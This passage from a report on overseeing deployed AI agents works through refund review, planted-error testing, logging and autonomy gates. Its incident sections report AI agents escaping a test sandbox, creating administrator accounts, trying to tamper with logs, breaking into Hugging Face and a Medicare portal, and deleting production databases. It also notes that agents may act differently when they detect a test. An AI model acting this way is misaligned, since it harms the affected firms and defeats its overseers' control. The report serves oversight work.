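| Pull requests with any human review | Fell from 89% to 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | Fell from 39% to 21% |
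| Pull requests with an automated AI review | Rose from about 19% to about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and to have approved the other pull requests with little scrutiny.

The company's records don't show that bad code got through. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed about the same, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Perhaps much of the old review was unnecessary, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear, since these measures miss security incidents and code that works but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. They studied one company, with generous budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so other firms may fare worse. Bodkin and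 colleagues likewise found that in leading open-source AI projects, output rose while human review comments per line of code fell.

He and colleagues advise firms to plan review capacity as carefully as output. A firm should set targets for how much work people review and how closely, decide in advance what may go through without review, and track what people no longer read. Human review fell at the software company because reviewers ran out of time, but the company should have chosen the level deliberately.

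Suppose a manager at the retailer wants a clerk to approve each of the 10,000 routine refunds every month. At three minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or about three full-time clerks. The agent gets 200 of the refunds wrong. If the clerks catch 13.6 percent of those errors, they stop 27 and miss 173.

The 13.6 percent comes from a different task, so it only illustrates the danger. Clerks might do much better, because they can check each refund against the order, or worse, because a wrong refund looks more ordinary than a clearly dangerous command.

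If the usual $4 handling cost covers ten minutes of a clerk's time, 500 hours of review costs $12,000. Stopping 27 errors at $60 each saves about $1,600. Stopping all 200 would save $12,000, just enough to cover the cost of the review.

Reviewers can also turn correct refunds into wrong ones. The agent gets 9,800 refunds right. If the clerks wrongly changed 1 percent of those, they would add 98 errors while removing 27. The retailer needs to measure both kinds of mistake, or it may count every change a clerk makes as a success.

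For other decisions, the firm can work out how good a reviewer has to be before the review is worth its cost:

break-even catch rate = cost of one review / (agent's error rate × cost of an error)

The table assumes that an error on a refund above $200 costs $400 and that reviewers never turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Clerks still handle account changes, so the last row shows what would happen if the agent handled them instead.

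| What a clerk reviews | Cost of one review | Expected cost of errors per case | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every routine refund, for three minutes | $1.20 | $1.20 | 100% |
| Refunds above $200, for ten minutes | $4 | $8 | 50% |
| Changes of payout account, for ten minutes | $4 | $50 | 8% |

The last row only compares review with no review, so it doesn't justify delegating account changes. Review would still need to reach the 81 percent catch rate calculated earlier for delegation to cost less than leaving the changes with a clerk.

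### Asking less often and giving reviewers more time

The contrast between prompts and plans suggests that a firm should ask for fewer approvals and make each one matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving every action is already becoming hard to sustain. It lists alternatives, including reviewing a plan before the agent carries it out, flagging irreversible actions, and letting people change a proposed action as well as accept or refuse it. OpenAI's Operator agent varies the check with the stakes. It asks for confirmation before consequential actions, requires someone to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk tasks.

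Suppose the retailer learns that 180 lamps from one batch have a faulty switch. The agent could ask the head of customer service for 180 separate approvals, or it could present one plan listing the batch number, the orders and the total refund. She is much more likely to read the plan. But a single oversight would then do more damage, because a wrong batch number would send all 180 refunds to the wrong customers. She should open a few of the orders herself before approving the plan, and the payment system should still apply its limits to each refund.

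Reviewers also need enough time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the code, so the figures don't prove that five more minutes would have revealed the other defects. But a firm that allows three minutes for a review that takes ten can hardly expect a careful one. If the retailer has 300 refunds above $200 in a month and each takes ten minutes to review properly, it needs 50 hours of review time. If it has only 30 hours, it would do better to raise the threshold so that fewer refunds need approval than to rush the clerks through all 300.

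The clerk should see the customer's message, the photographs and the order record as well as the agent's summary, because a thief who fools the agent may also fool the clerk through that summary. According to the Singapore Consensus, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit reviewers' automation bias with summaries that look harmless.

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong. The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. The difference may come from the newer systems or from the tasks, and the later finding is only a correlation. The safest explanation is probably one that gives facts the clerk can check against the records, such as the order number, the price paid and the delivery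 date, rather than a fluent paragraph about why the customer seems honest.

For the largest refunds, the retailer could hide the agent's answer until the clerk has written down her own. She then can't simply accept the agent's figure, and if the two differ, she has a reason to look again. This takes as long as doing the work without an agent, so it makes sense only for a small number of expensive cases.

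Rotation has less evidence behind it. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's study suggests that reviewers get worse as they see more prompts, but the company didn't test whether a break or a change of task restores their attention. Rotation would be easy to try. Under the cautious manager's plan, a clerk who spends three minutes on each refund would reach her fiftieth after two and a half hours, before lunch. With 300 large refunds a month shared among several clerks, nobody would come close to 50 in a morning. Rotation also lets more people practice handling claims, which helps because reviewers can lose the skill they need (see "Keeping the skills to supervise and take over").

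### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The retailer can plant errors to get its own figure in place of the borrowed 13.6 percent. Someone outside customer service, perhaps on the finance director's team, copies old claims and adds to each one the kind of mistake the agent makes, such as a misread discount code. They then put the copies in the approval queue among the real refunds. The payment system has to recognize the copies and block payment if a clerk approves one. The clerks should know that some cases are planted, but not which.

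A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors clerks catch. If the clerks catch 8 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 22 and 61 percent. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to between 31 and 50 percent. With ten planted errors a month, the retailer would need ten months to reach 100, so it should pool the results from all its clerks rather than rank them individually. Planting many more each month would speed this up, but clerks who see errors constantly may check more carefully than usual, which would make the measured rate too high.

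If the catch rate on refunds above $200 is well below the 50 percent break-even rate, the approval step costs more than it saves. The retailer could then improve the screen, give the clerks more time or lower the maximum refund. The catch rate belongs in the authorization record with the agent's test results, because the retailer's approval of larger refunds assumes that the clerks catch errors.

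Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though probably not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable. The programmers' success rate also rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they saw how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of that rise, but the result is still a reason to tell clerks promptly which planted errors they missed.

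A reviewer can catch a planted error without understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a different test for companies that build AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the work stops until they can. Nobody has yet shown that such audits reduce harm, but the retailer could easily run a small version. A supervisor could pick five large refunds from the previous week and ask the clerk who approved them why each amount was right.

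### Letting reviewers refuse

A reviewer who sees a problem must be able to act on it without being penalized. TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* quotes Dan Leiva, who runs an advisory firm, as saying that nobody will push the red button if pushing it carries a penalty. This is a practitioner's opinion rather than a research finding, but a firm could easily create such a penalty without intending to. If the retailer rates clerks on refunds closed per hour, every rejection lowers a clerk's score, because she has to write to the customer and reopen the case. The retailer should take approvals out of that target, and it shouldn't criticize a clerk who stops the agent for a good reason that turns out to be wrong.

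Accountability has been found to make people check more carefully, so the retailer can hold a clerk responsible for looking at the evidence before she approves a refund, as long as she has time to do so. It shouldn't hold her responsible for the agent's error rate, which she can't change. The people who granted the authority and accepted the risk are responsible for that.

### Using a second AI as a reviewer

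A second AI can read every refund for much less than a clerk would cost, and it may catch errors that a tired person would miss. But if it uses the same model as the agent, it may repeat the agent's mistakes. Choosing a model from another supplier should reduce this risk. Vaccaro and colleagues used such a model to audit their automated analysis in 2026, but they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

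People and software can also miss the same errors. In Anthropic's test, people stopped about 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the automated check also blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (about 5 percent) that it missed. A clerk who reviews work that a second AI has passed may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than she usually does.

The second AI may end up replacing a firm's reviewers when the firm meant it to support them, as largely happened at the company He and colleagues studied. The retailer should decide beforehand which refunds a clerk will still read. It can test the second AI on the planted errors too, to see which ones both the AI and the clerks miss. Where a fixed rule in the payment system can cover those errors, it is the best defense against them.

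## Monitoring agents at work and stopping them

The refund agent handles about 333 refunds a day, and most of the money goes out before anyone at the retailer has looked at the claim. If the agent starts making a new kind of mistake, the retailer can only find out afterwards. The cost depends on how long the retailer takes to notice and how quickly staff can then stop the agent.

### What to record

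A good log entry lets someone who wasn't there work out what the agent did and put it right. For one refund, it might look like this:

| What the log records | Example |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | Refund agent, copy 3 |
| On whose authority | Authorization record in force from 12 October 2026; no clerk's approval required |
| Which version | Version numbers of the model, the instructions and the tools |
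| What it relied on | The customer's message, the order and the courier's record |
| What changed | $60 sent to the card that paid; order status changed from "delivered" to "refunded" |
| When | 03:12 on 14 October |

If the wrong refunds began with a new model, the retailer can use the version numbers to list every payment that version made instead of rereading a month of claims. The log needs to include the old order status as well as the new one so that a clerk can restore it.

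The payment system and the order database should write these entries, because the agent's own account of its work may be wrong. Models involved in this July's attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, sometimes tried to tamper with their message logs. OpenAI, which was testing the models, said none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read.

A firm that buys an agent depends on the supplier for much of this information. Singapore's framework tells firms to look for features including a separate identity for each agent and detailed logs of its tool use and access history, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. If a product lacks these features, the firm should consider another one. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*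 (2026), cybersecurity agencies from five countries also ask for continuing visibility of what agents do. TechNation lists "obscure event records" among the risks this guidance covers.

### What to watch

As in the test, staff should count errors by type, because a new fault may barely change the overall error rate. If the agent misreads 40 discount codes a month instead of 20, the count for that type of error doubles, but the overall error rate on 10,000 refunds rises only from 2 to 2.2 percent.

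Small payments can also add up without any of them looking wrong. Forty refunds of $45 to one address in a month come to $1,800, and no clerk would have to approve any of them. The retailer should therefore total refunds by customer, address, card and product as well as by day, because small, steady errors can go unnoticed in the daily total and stay under the daily cap.

If rejected requests rise from two a week to 30 a day, it may mean that the agent is misapplying its instructions or that someone is testing its limits before trying a smaller amount. Rejections are easy to ignore because a rejected request costs the firm no money.

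Overrides are harder to interpret. If clerks overturn more of the agent's proposals than before, the agent has probably got worse, but a fall may mean either that the agent has improved or that the clerks have stopped checking. The planted errors from the previous section can help tell which. Complaints reveal few overpayments, but they are still worth counting, and they should go to a person. If the refund agent answers the complaints inbox, it will be replying to complaints about itself, and the head of customer service may never see them.

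### How quickly random checks find a new fault

Suppose an update causes the agent to pay 5 percent of its refunds wrongly, which adds about 17 errors a day to the usual number, at a cost of $60 each. Few customers will report the extra money, so the retailer's best chance of noticing is to have a clerk check a random sample of refunds as they go out.

On average, she needs 20 checks to find the first case:

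average checks to the first case = 1 / fault rate = 1 / 0.05 = 20

The number of wrong refunds by then depends on the share she checks:

average wrong refunds by the first case = 1 / share checked

| | Check 2% of refunds | Check 10% of refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Checks a day | About 7 | About 33 |
| Average time to the first case | 3 days | 0.6 days |
| Wrong refunds by then | 50 | 10 |
| Cost by then | $3,000 | $600 |
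| Time exceeded in one case out of 20 | 8.8 days | 1.8 days |
| Cost by that time | About $8,800 | About $1,800 |

A rarer fault takes longer to find, but the agent sends the same number of wrong refunds before the clerk finds it, because the fault rate doesn't appear in the second formula. If the fault hit only 0.5 percent of refunds, a 2 percent check would take about 30 days to find it, and the agent would again have sent 50 wrong refunds.

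These figures are optimistic because they depend on the clerk spotting every wrong refund she checks and recognizing the first case as something new. If she spots half, the delay and the cost double. She may also mistake the first case for an ordinary error, because the agent already gets 2 percent of refunds wrong and one of those errors will appear in her sample about once a week. If the retailer suspects a fault only after three similar cases, the 2 percent check takes nine days on average and the fault costs $9,000.

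Each check takes three minutes and costs $1.20, so the larger sample costs $1,200 a month and the smaller one $240. The extra $960 a month pays for itself if a fault like this appears more than once every two and a half months. Suppliers release new models about that often, so the retailer could check 10 percent of refunds for two weeks after each model change and 2 percent the rest of the time. It should keep checking some refunds between model changes because a fault can also start when someone changes the format of a discount code.

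The clerk's time should go to errors that a program can't find, such as a refund for damage that the photograph doesn't show.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents in the test got out of their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of answers to the test. OpenAI has published a technical report from which the company's detection of the problem can be followed day by day:

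| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team notices agents in a training run leaving one another messages in a shared system and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a security test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared system fails. Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, take the system offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
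| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Another alert at OpenAI starts an investigation, with no known link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies match their records |
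| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to work out that its own agents had done it. Hugging Face found the intrusion much sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the attack within days.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but says this is clearer in hindsight. People at the company saw the messages in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

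A retailer could have the same problem on a smaller scale. An engineer notices some rejected payments, a clerk hears from a puzzled customer, and the finance team sees that refunds are a little high. Each has a harmless explanation for what they saw. If all three write to the same incident list and one person reads it each day, that person has a much better chance of connecting the reports.

Before the restart on 7 July, responders had blocked the routes they knew about, but by 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet. A firm needs some idea of why an agent went outside its limits before restarting it. If the refund agent keeps trying to exceed $200 because its instructions are to satisfy every customer, blocking one kind of payment may lead it to try another.

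### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government described the impact as minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

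Discovering the access was the slow part. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time.

| Australian date | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
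| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the weakness and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI had records of the agent's activity all along. After the attack on Hugging Face, it began reviewing billions of past runs and found the incident. It then took about another month to tell the Australian government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this was "way too long".

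The email went to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. A weekend then passed before the team began to test the claim. These delays are short compared with OpenAI's, but they would matter a lot if an agent were still sending out money. The retailer should ask its AI supplier to agree to a deadline for reporting incidents, and should give the supplier a phone number that someone answers at night.

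### Stopping in the right order

When staff suspect a serious fault, they should pause the agent, revoke its access, restore the records, tell the people affected and continue the work by hand. Some of these steps can overlap, but there is no point restoring records while the agent is still changing them.

A pause stops the agent from starting new work. It should also cover every copy of the agent and any payments already in a queue, which are easy to overlook. After OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, staff did not report until 23 July that all work using that family of models had stopped. They found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The retailer should rehearse the pause during a quiet hour and time how long it takes until the last payment leaves.

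Revoking access means canceling the credentials that let the agent reach the payment system and the order database. Pausing the agent may depend on its own software working properly, but a payment system can reject a canceled credential whatever the agent does. Staff also need to look for access that nobody meant the agent to have. At OpenAI, responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. A rehearsal can reveal whether revoking access would disrupt other systems. If the refund agent and the website's checkout use the same credential, canceling it stops the shop from taking orders, so an engineer on duty at night might hesitate to do it.

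Before restoring anything, staff should save a copy of the logs and the damaged records, because the repair could destroy evidence of what went wrong. The retailer can then use the log to find the affected refunds and put back their old values. It shouldn't just load yesterday's database, because that would lose every order since then. The team can rehearse by damaging some test records and checking whether it can repair them from the log and the backups.

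Those affected may include customers, the bank, other firms and a regulator. In the European Union, a firm generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to notify the authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That leaves little time to work out who should write the notice. The retailer should keep draft messages and a contact list, and occasionally call the numbers to check that they work. Customers who received too much money need a particularly careful message, because the mistake was the retailer's.

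Meanwhile, customers keep asking for refunds. At ten minutes each, 333 refunds take about 56 hours, or a full day for roughly seven clerks. If the retailer has only three clerks available, it has to decide which claims go first and tell the other customers to expect a delay. Running one morning without the agent would show how quickly a backlog builds and whether the clerks can still do the work (see "Keeping the skills to supervise and take over").

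### A deleted course platform

In February, a coding agent destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, recounts the incident hour by hour in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and Fortune (2026) also reported it.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He had put it in the same set-up as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although the agent had advised him to keep the two apart. He had also changed computers and left behind the file that listed the existing systems. Without it, the agent began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of them, stopped the agent and asked it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he gave it the old file, which listed the live systems. The agent then used a command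 that deleted everything listed in the file, and Grigorev let it run because it seemed a sensible way to clean up.

He discovered the damage soon afterwards, at about 11 p.m., because the course platform was down. The database had held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. The automatic backups had disappeared with it.

Around midnight, he paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10 percent to his cloud bill. AWS found a copy he couldn't see, and its engineers spent the next day restoring it. The platform came back about 24 hours after the deletion. One table of answers alone had more than 1.9 million rows. If AWS hadn't found the copy, the older courses' records would have been permanently lost.

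The detection delay was very short here, as it often is when a failure takes a website down. Most of the lost time went on recovery. Grigorev admits he had never fully tested whether he could restore the database. He now keeps backups that the same deletion command can't reach, and an automated routine restores the latest backup every night and checks that the restored database can answer a query. He has also stopped letting agents run commands on the infrastructure, and makes every deletion himself.

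### Actions that nobody can reverse

How an agent deletes data can affect whether the deletion is reversible. In April, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data and that PocketOS had to start rebuilding records by hand.

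PocketOS used a hosting company called Railway. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's software interface, where deletion took effect at once. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, says the company later recovered the data and has extended the 48-hour delay to the interface. Other customers couldn't count on a recovery. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion through the interface was immediate and permanent.

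The retailer should therefore test the exact route its agent uses. The "undo" button on a clerk's screen may do nothing for a payment the agent sent through another connection.

Some of the refund agent's actions cannot be undone. A customer may have spent an overpayment before the retailer asks for it back. If the agent emails her address to a stranger, the retailer can apologize, but the stranger has already read it. A customer whose valid claim the agent refused may already have paid for a repair. For these actions, the retailer has to rely on limits, delays and checkpoints before the agent acts, because stopping it afterward is too late.

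### False alarms

A sensitive alarm will often go off when nothing is wrong. Suppose the retailer's alarm goes off by chance on one day in 20, or about 18 times a year, and real faults appear four times a year. Even if the alarm detects all four, more than 80 percent of its alerts will be false.

The alarm may still be worth having. At the usual rate of $24 an hour for a clerk, spending an hour on each of 18 false alarms costs $432, while the fault in the earlier example costs about $1,000 a day. The larger risk is that after a dozen false alarms, staff assume the next one is false too, much as people stop reading permission prompts.

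OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. This rule suits the refund agent, because most customers can wait until morning for their money. It is much less suitable for an agent that blocks stolen cards, since thieves could use the cards during a pause. The retailer should decide in advance which alerts stop the agent, which wake someone and which can wait for the daily list. An attempt to change a payout account should stop the agent, while a small rise in complaints can probably wait for the list.

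### Watching the clerks as well

A log of the agent's work also records which clerk approved each refund, how long she had the file open and how often she disagreed with the agent. The firm needs some of this data to find careless approvals, but managers will be tempted to use it to rank staff. That would discourage careful review, just as a target for refunds closed per hour would.

The retailer should tell clerks what it records and why, and use pooled figures unless it is investigating a particular incident. It should also limit who can see individual records and how long it keeps them. In the European Union, data protection law covers these records as well as the customers' messages in the same log. A firm that stores every screen and keystroke in case they prove useful will find that hard to justify, and a breach would expose more data.

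### Logs that nobody reads

Firms can easily record more, but the Medicare case shows that records help little if nobody reads them. The retailer could assign a named person to read each log and answer a specific question, such as whether the agent tried to exceed its authority the previous day. If nobody can think of a question for a log, the firm should consider not collecting that data, unless it needs the data for investigations or the law requires it.

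AI can do much of the log reading. Hugging Face used it to analyze more than 17,000 events from the attack and finished in hours instead of days. At first, the commercial models it tried blocked the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The company had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. It advises other firms to have such a model ready.

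The simplest way to check whether anyone is monitoring the agent is to stage a forbidden action. An engineer could use a test account to make the agent request a forbidden $1,500 refund at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, then time how long it takes for someone to call her. If the call comes on Monday afternoon, the retailer takes about 36 hours to detect that kind of event, even if its alerts are set to arrive sooner.

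## Raising and lowering autonomy on evidence

The retailer now has test results for its agent, a way to measure its clerks' catch rate and a log of live errors, which it can use to decide whether to give the agent more or less autonomy. The head of customer service would like the agent to take over changes of payout account when its authorization record comes up for renewal in January. Clerks still handle all 200 of these changes each month, but the supplier claims that its latest model is far better at checking who a customer is.

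### Four steps and a promotion gate

Firms usually widen an agent's autonomy in steps, and one agent can be on different steps for different decisions:

| Step | What the agent does | What people do | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests | Finds the records and proposes an action | Carry out the work | Changes of payout account |
| 2. Acts after approval | Prepares the action and waits | Approve or refuse each one | Refunds from $200 to $1,000 |
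| 3. Acts with sampled review | Acts at once | Check a share of the work afterward | Routine refunds |
| 4. Acts within limits | Acts at once | Respond to alerts and exceptions | Nothing yet |

The biggest change comes between the second and third steps, because people stop checking before the action and start checking after it. The retailer can accept that for a $60 refund. For an account change, a clerk who checks the next day may find the problem only after a thief has the money. The third step would make sense for these changes only if the retailer put a hold on payments to new accounts.

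A promotion gate is the evidence a firm requires before it widens an agent's autonomy or authority. The gate for account changes might look like this:

| What the gate states | The retailer's terms |
|---|---|
| Decision and step | Changes of payout account, from step 1 to step 3 |
| Version | One tested combination of model, instructions and tools |
| Cases | Every live request in order, with none left out |
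| Check | A clerk decides first, without seeing the agent's answer, and confirms the change with the customer |
| Error | Any change the customer did not ask for, even if nobody loses money |
| Pass mark | An error rate below the break-even rate of 0.274 percent, with 95 percent confidence |
| After an error | The owners investigate, and the error stays in the count |
| Return to step 1 | Any wrong change, or a new version |
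| Signatures | Chief operating officer and finance director |

If the clerk and the agent disagree, a third person has to find out who was right, because the clerks themselves have an error rate of 0.2 percent.

Without a rule about what happens after an error, the team could restart the count and try again. An agent exactly at the break-even rate has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 40 percent.

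### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent handles n cases without an error. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The firm wants to find the error rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

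According to the rule of three in statistics, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate after n cases without an error is about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, but if it were higher than 3/n, a run of n cases without an error would happen less than one time in 20.

A clean month of 200 account changes gives an upper bound of 1.5 percent, which doesn't even rule out the 1 percent error rate that made the agent too expensive in the first place. To get below break-even, the retailer needs:

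n = 3 / 0.00274 ≈ 1,095 cases

At 200 a month, that takes about 5.5 months. The typical leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index for about seven weeks, and the retailer's supplier releases a new version every two or three months. By the time the retailer finishes its count, the supplier will probably have replaced the version twice.

The gate is also hard on good agents:

| Agent's true error rate | Chance of 1,095 clean cases |
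|---|---|
| 1% (the agent so far) | Almost zero |
| 0.274% (break-even) | 5% |
| 0.2% (the same as the clerks) | 11% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.05% | 58% |

The clerks themselves would fail this test about nine times in ten. The gate can allow one error if the firm collects more cases. The upper bound is then about 4.7/n, so the retailer would need about 1,730 cases, or almost nine months. Bad agents fail much sooner, since one that gets 1 percent of changes wrong will make its first mistake after 100 cases on average, or about two weeks.

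These figures hold only if the check finds every error. If it finds half of them, the retailer needs twice as many cases. If it finds 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that people stopped in Anthropic's test, collecting enough cases takes more than three years. The clerk therefore confirms each change with the customer instead of glancing at the agent's work.

The clerks are already handling these changes, so running the agent alongside them adds only 30 cents a case, or about $330 for the whole count, which is too little to be the obstacle.

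### Shortening the wait

The retailer can start by replaying past account changes with the agent. It has thousands on record, and the agent could work through 1,095 of them overnight. Any thefts among them have probably come to light by now, and the firm can repeat the replay for each new version of the agent. However, the agent can't ask a past customer a question, and the thieves in those records were trying to fool a clerk. The retailer should treat a clean replay as a reason to begin the live count, and perhaps to shorten it, but not to skip it.

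The retailer could also pool live cases from two versions of the agent. Suppose the old version has handled 800 changes without an error and the new one 400. Together they give an upper bound of 0.25 percent on the error rate, which passes. If the retailer counts each old case as half a case because the model has changed, the total falls to 800 and the bound rises to 0.375 percent, which fails. No formula can determine how much an old case should count, so the retailer should set the discount before anyone knows which one would give the desired result.

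Staged release reduces the damage during the wait. If the agent makes only 20 of the 200 monthly changes and still gets 1 percent wrong, the retailer's expected loss from its errors falls from $10,000 a month to $1,000. The agent can still propose the other 180 changes, so the count doesn't slow down.

The retailer could also keep the older model for this one decision and use the newer one for refunds. The evidence then remains valid until the supplier retires the older model. If that happens a year after release, and the count takes 5.5 months, the retailer can use the evidence for about half a year. Meanwhile, the older model keeps its weaknesses, and thieves have more time to find them.

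Tighter limits help most, because a cheaper error raises the break-even rate. The retailer could hold back anything above a fixed amount from every new account, whoever made the change, until someone has confirmed it:

| Most the retailer can lose on one error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Time at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.274% | 1,095 | 5.5 months |
| $1,000 | 0.57% | 527 | 2.6 months |
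| $400 | 1.125% | 267 | 1.3 months |

The table leaves out the cost of confirming the larger payments, which depends on how many there are. Even so, it gives the head of customer service a realistic plan. The clerks will handle about 700 changes between 12 October and the renewal on 26 January, which is too few for the original gate but more than enough for one with a $400 limit.

### What clean cases can't show

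A clean run is weak evidence against rare disasters. Suppose one account change in 5,000 exposes a flaw that lets a thief take $250,000. That adds $50 to the expected cost of every change, more than three times the clerk's entire cost per change. Yet the flaw has an 80 percent chance of not appearing in 1,095 cases. The retailer will never handle enough changes to measure a risk that small, so its only practical defense is to limit how much the agent can lose in one night.

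The cases also reflect the conditions in which the firm collected them. Results from October and November may not hold in January, when returns double and customers are in a hurry. Criminals also adapt, and promoting the agent could itself prompt them to, since they have little reason to study an agent that can only make suggestions.

The rule of three assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. Copies of an agent break this assumption because they share a model and instructions. If five copies each handle 219 changes, the retailer has 1,095 cases but has tested only one agent. The firm should also count 40 nearly identical requests as closer to one case than to 40, and look for varied situations as well as a high total.

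Finally, an agent may behave differently if there are signs that it is in a test, such as a customer called "Test User" or an account that never receives any money. The retailer can reduce this problem by scoring the agent on live requests, which is another reason not to rely only on old or invented cases. Live requests can't remove the problem entirely, because an agent whose suggestions never take effect is still in a different situation from one that moves money.

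### A policy that adjusts authority continuously

A promotion gate leaves a lot of information unused. An agent with 1,000 clean cases has the same autonomy as one with none, then moves up two steps after 95 more. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a policy that adjusts an AI's authority with each recommendation it makes. Dixon intends the policy for organizations in many fields, from healthcare to manufacturing, but tests it only on investment decisions.

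The firm's final decision is a blend of two recommendations:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference recommendation comes from a process that the firm has validated independently of the AI. The policy chooses α, the AI's share of the authority, between 0 and 1. It bases this choice on the two recommendations, the firm's current beliefs about its environment, a measure of risk and the AI's track record. The AI's stated confidence is recorded separately, and a change in it alone doesn't affect α.

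The beliefs concern conditions that the firm can't observe directly, such as whether a market is calm or heading for a crash. At the retailer, the hidden condition might be whether an organized gang is currently targeting payout accounts. The policy updates these beliefs with Bayes' rule, in two stages. It first allows for the possibility that conditions have changed since the last decision, and then weighs the result by the AI's new evidence:

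new belief in a condition ∝ AI's evidence for it × expected belief before the evidence

Suppose the retailer thought yesterday that there was a 10 percent chance of an attack. From past experience, a quiet day has a 5 percent chance of turning into an attack, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of continuing. Before looking at today's messages, the retailer should therefore put the chance at 12.5 percent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8). The AI reads the messages and puts 70 percent on an attack and 30 percent on normal business. The new belief is:

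(0.7 × 0.125) / (0.7 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875) = 25%

Dixon then calculates "Belief-at-Risk" by multiplying the firm's uncertainty, one plus a measure of how sharply its beliefs have just moved, and the average loss it expects under those beliefs. In the example, Belief-at-Risk rises almost fivefold if the beliefs had been steady until yesterday. A higher Belief-at-Risk counts against giving the AI a larger share of authority. The policy also weighs other costs, such as ordinary risk and the expense of human intervention, and takes future decisions into account, because today's decision affects what the firm will learn for tomorrow's.

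Oddly, the formula puts Belief-at-Risk at zero when the retailer is certain that an attack is under way, because its uncertainty is then zero. That leaves only the other penalties to restrain the AI. Dixon considers the exact formula replaceable, and a firm that adopted the policy would be wise to replace it.

Dixon tested the policy on simulated markets, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The average annual growth was:

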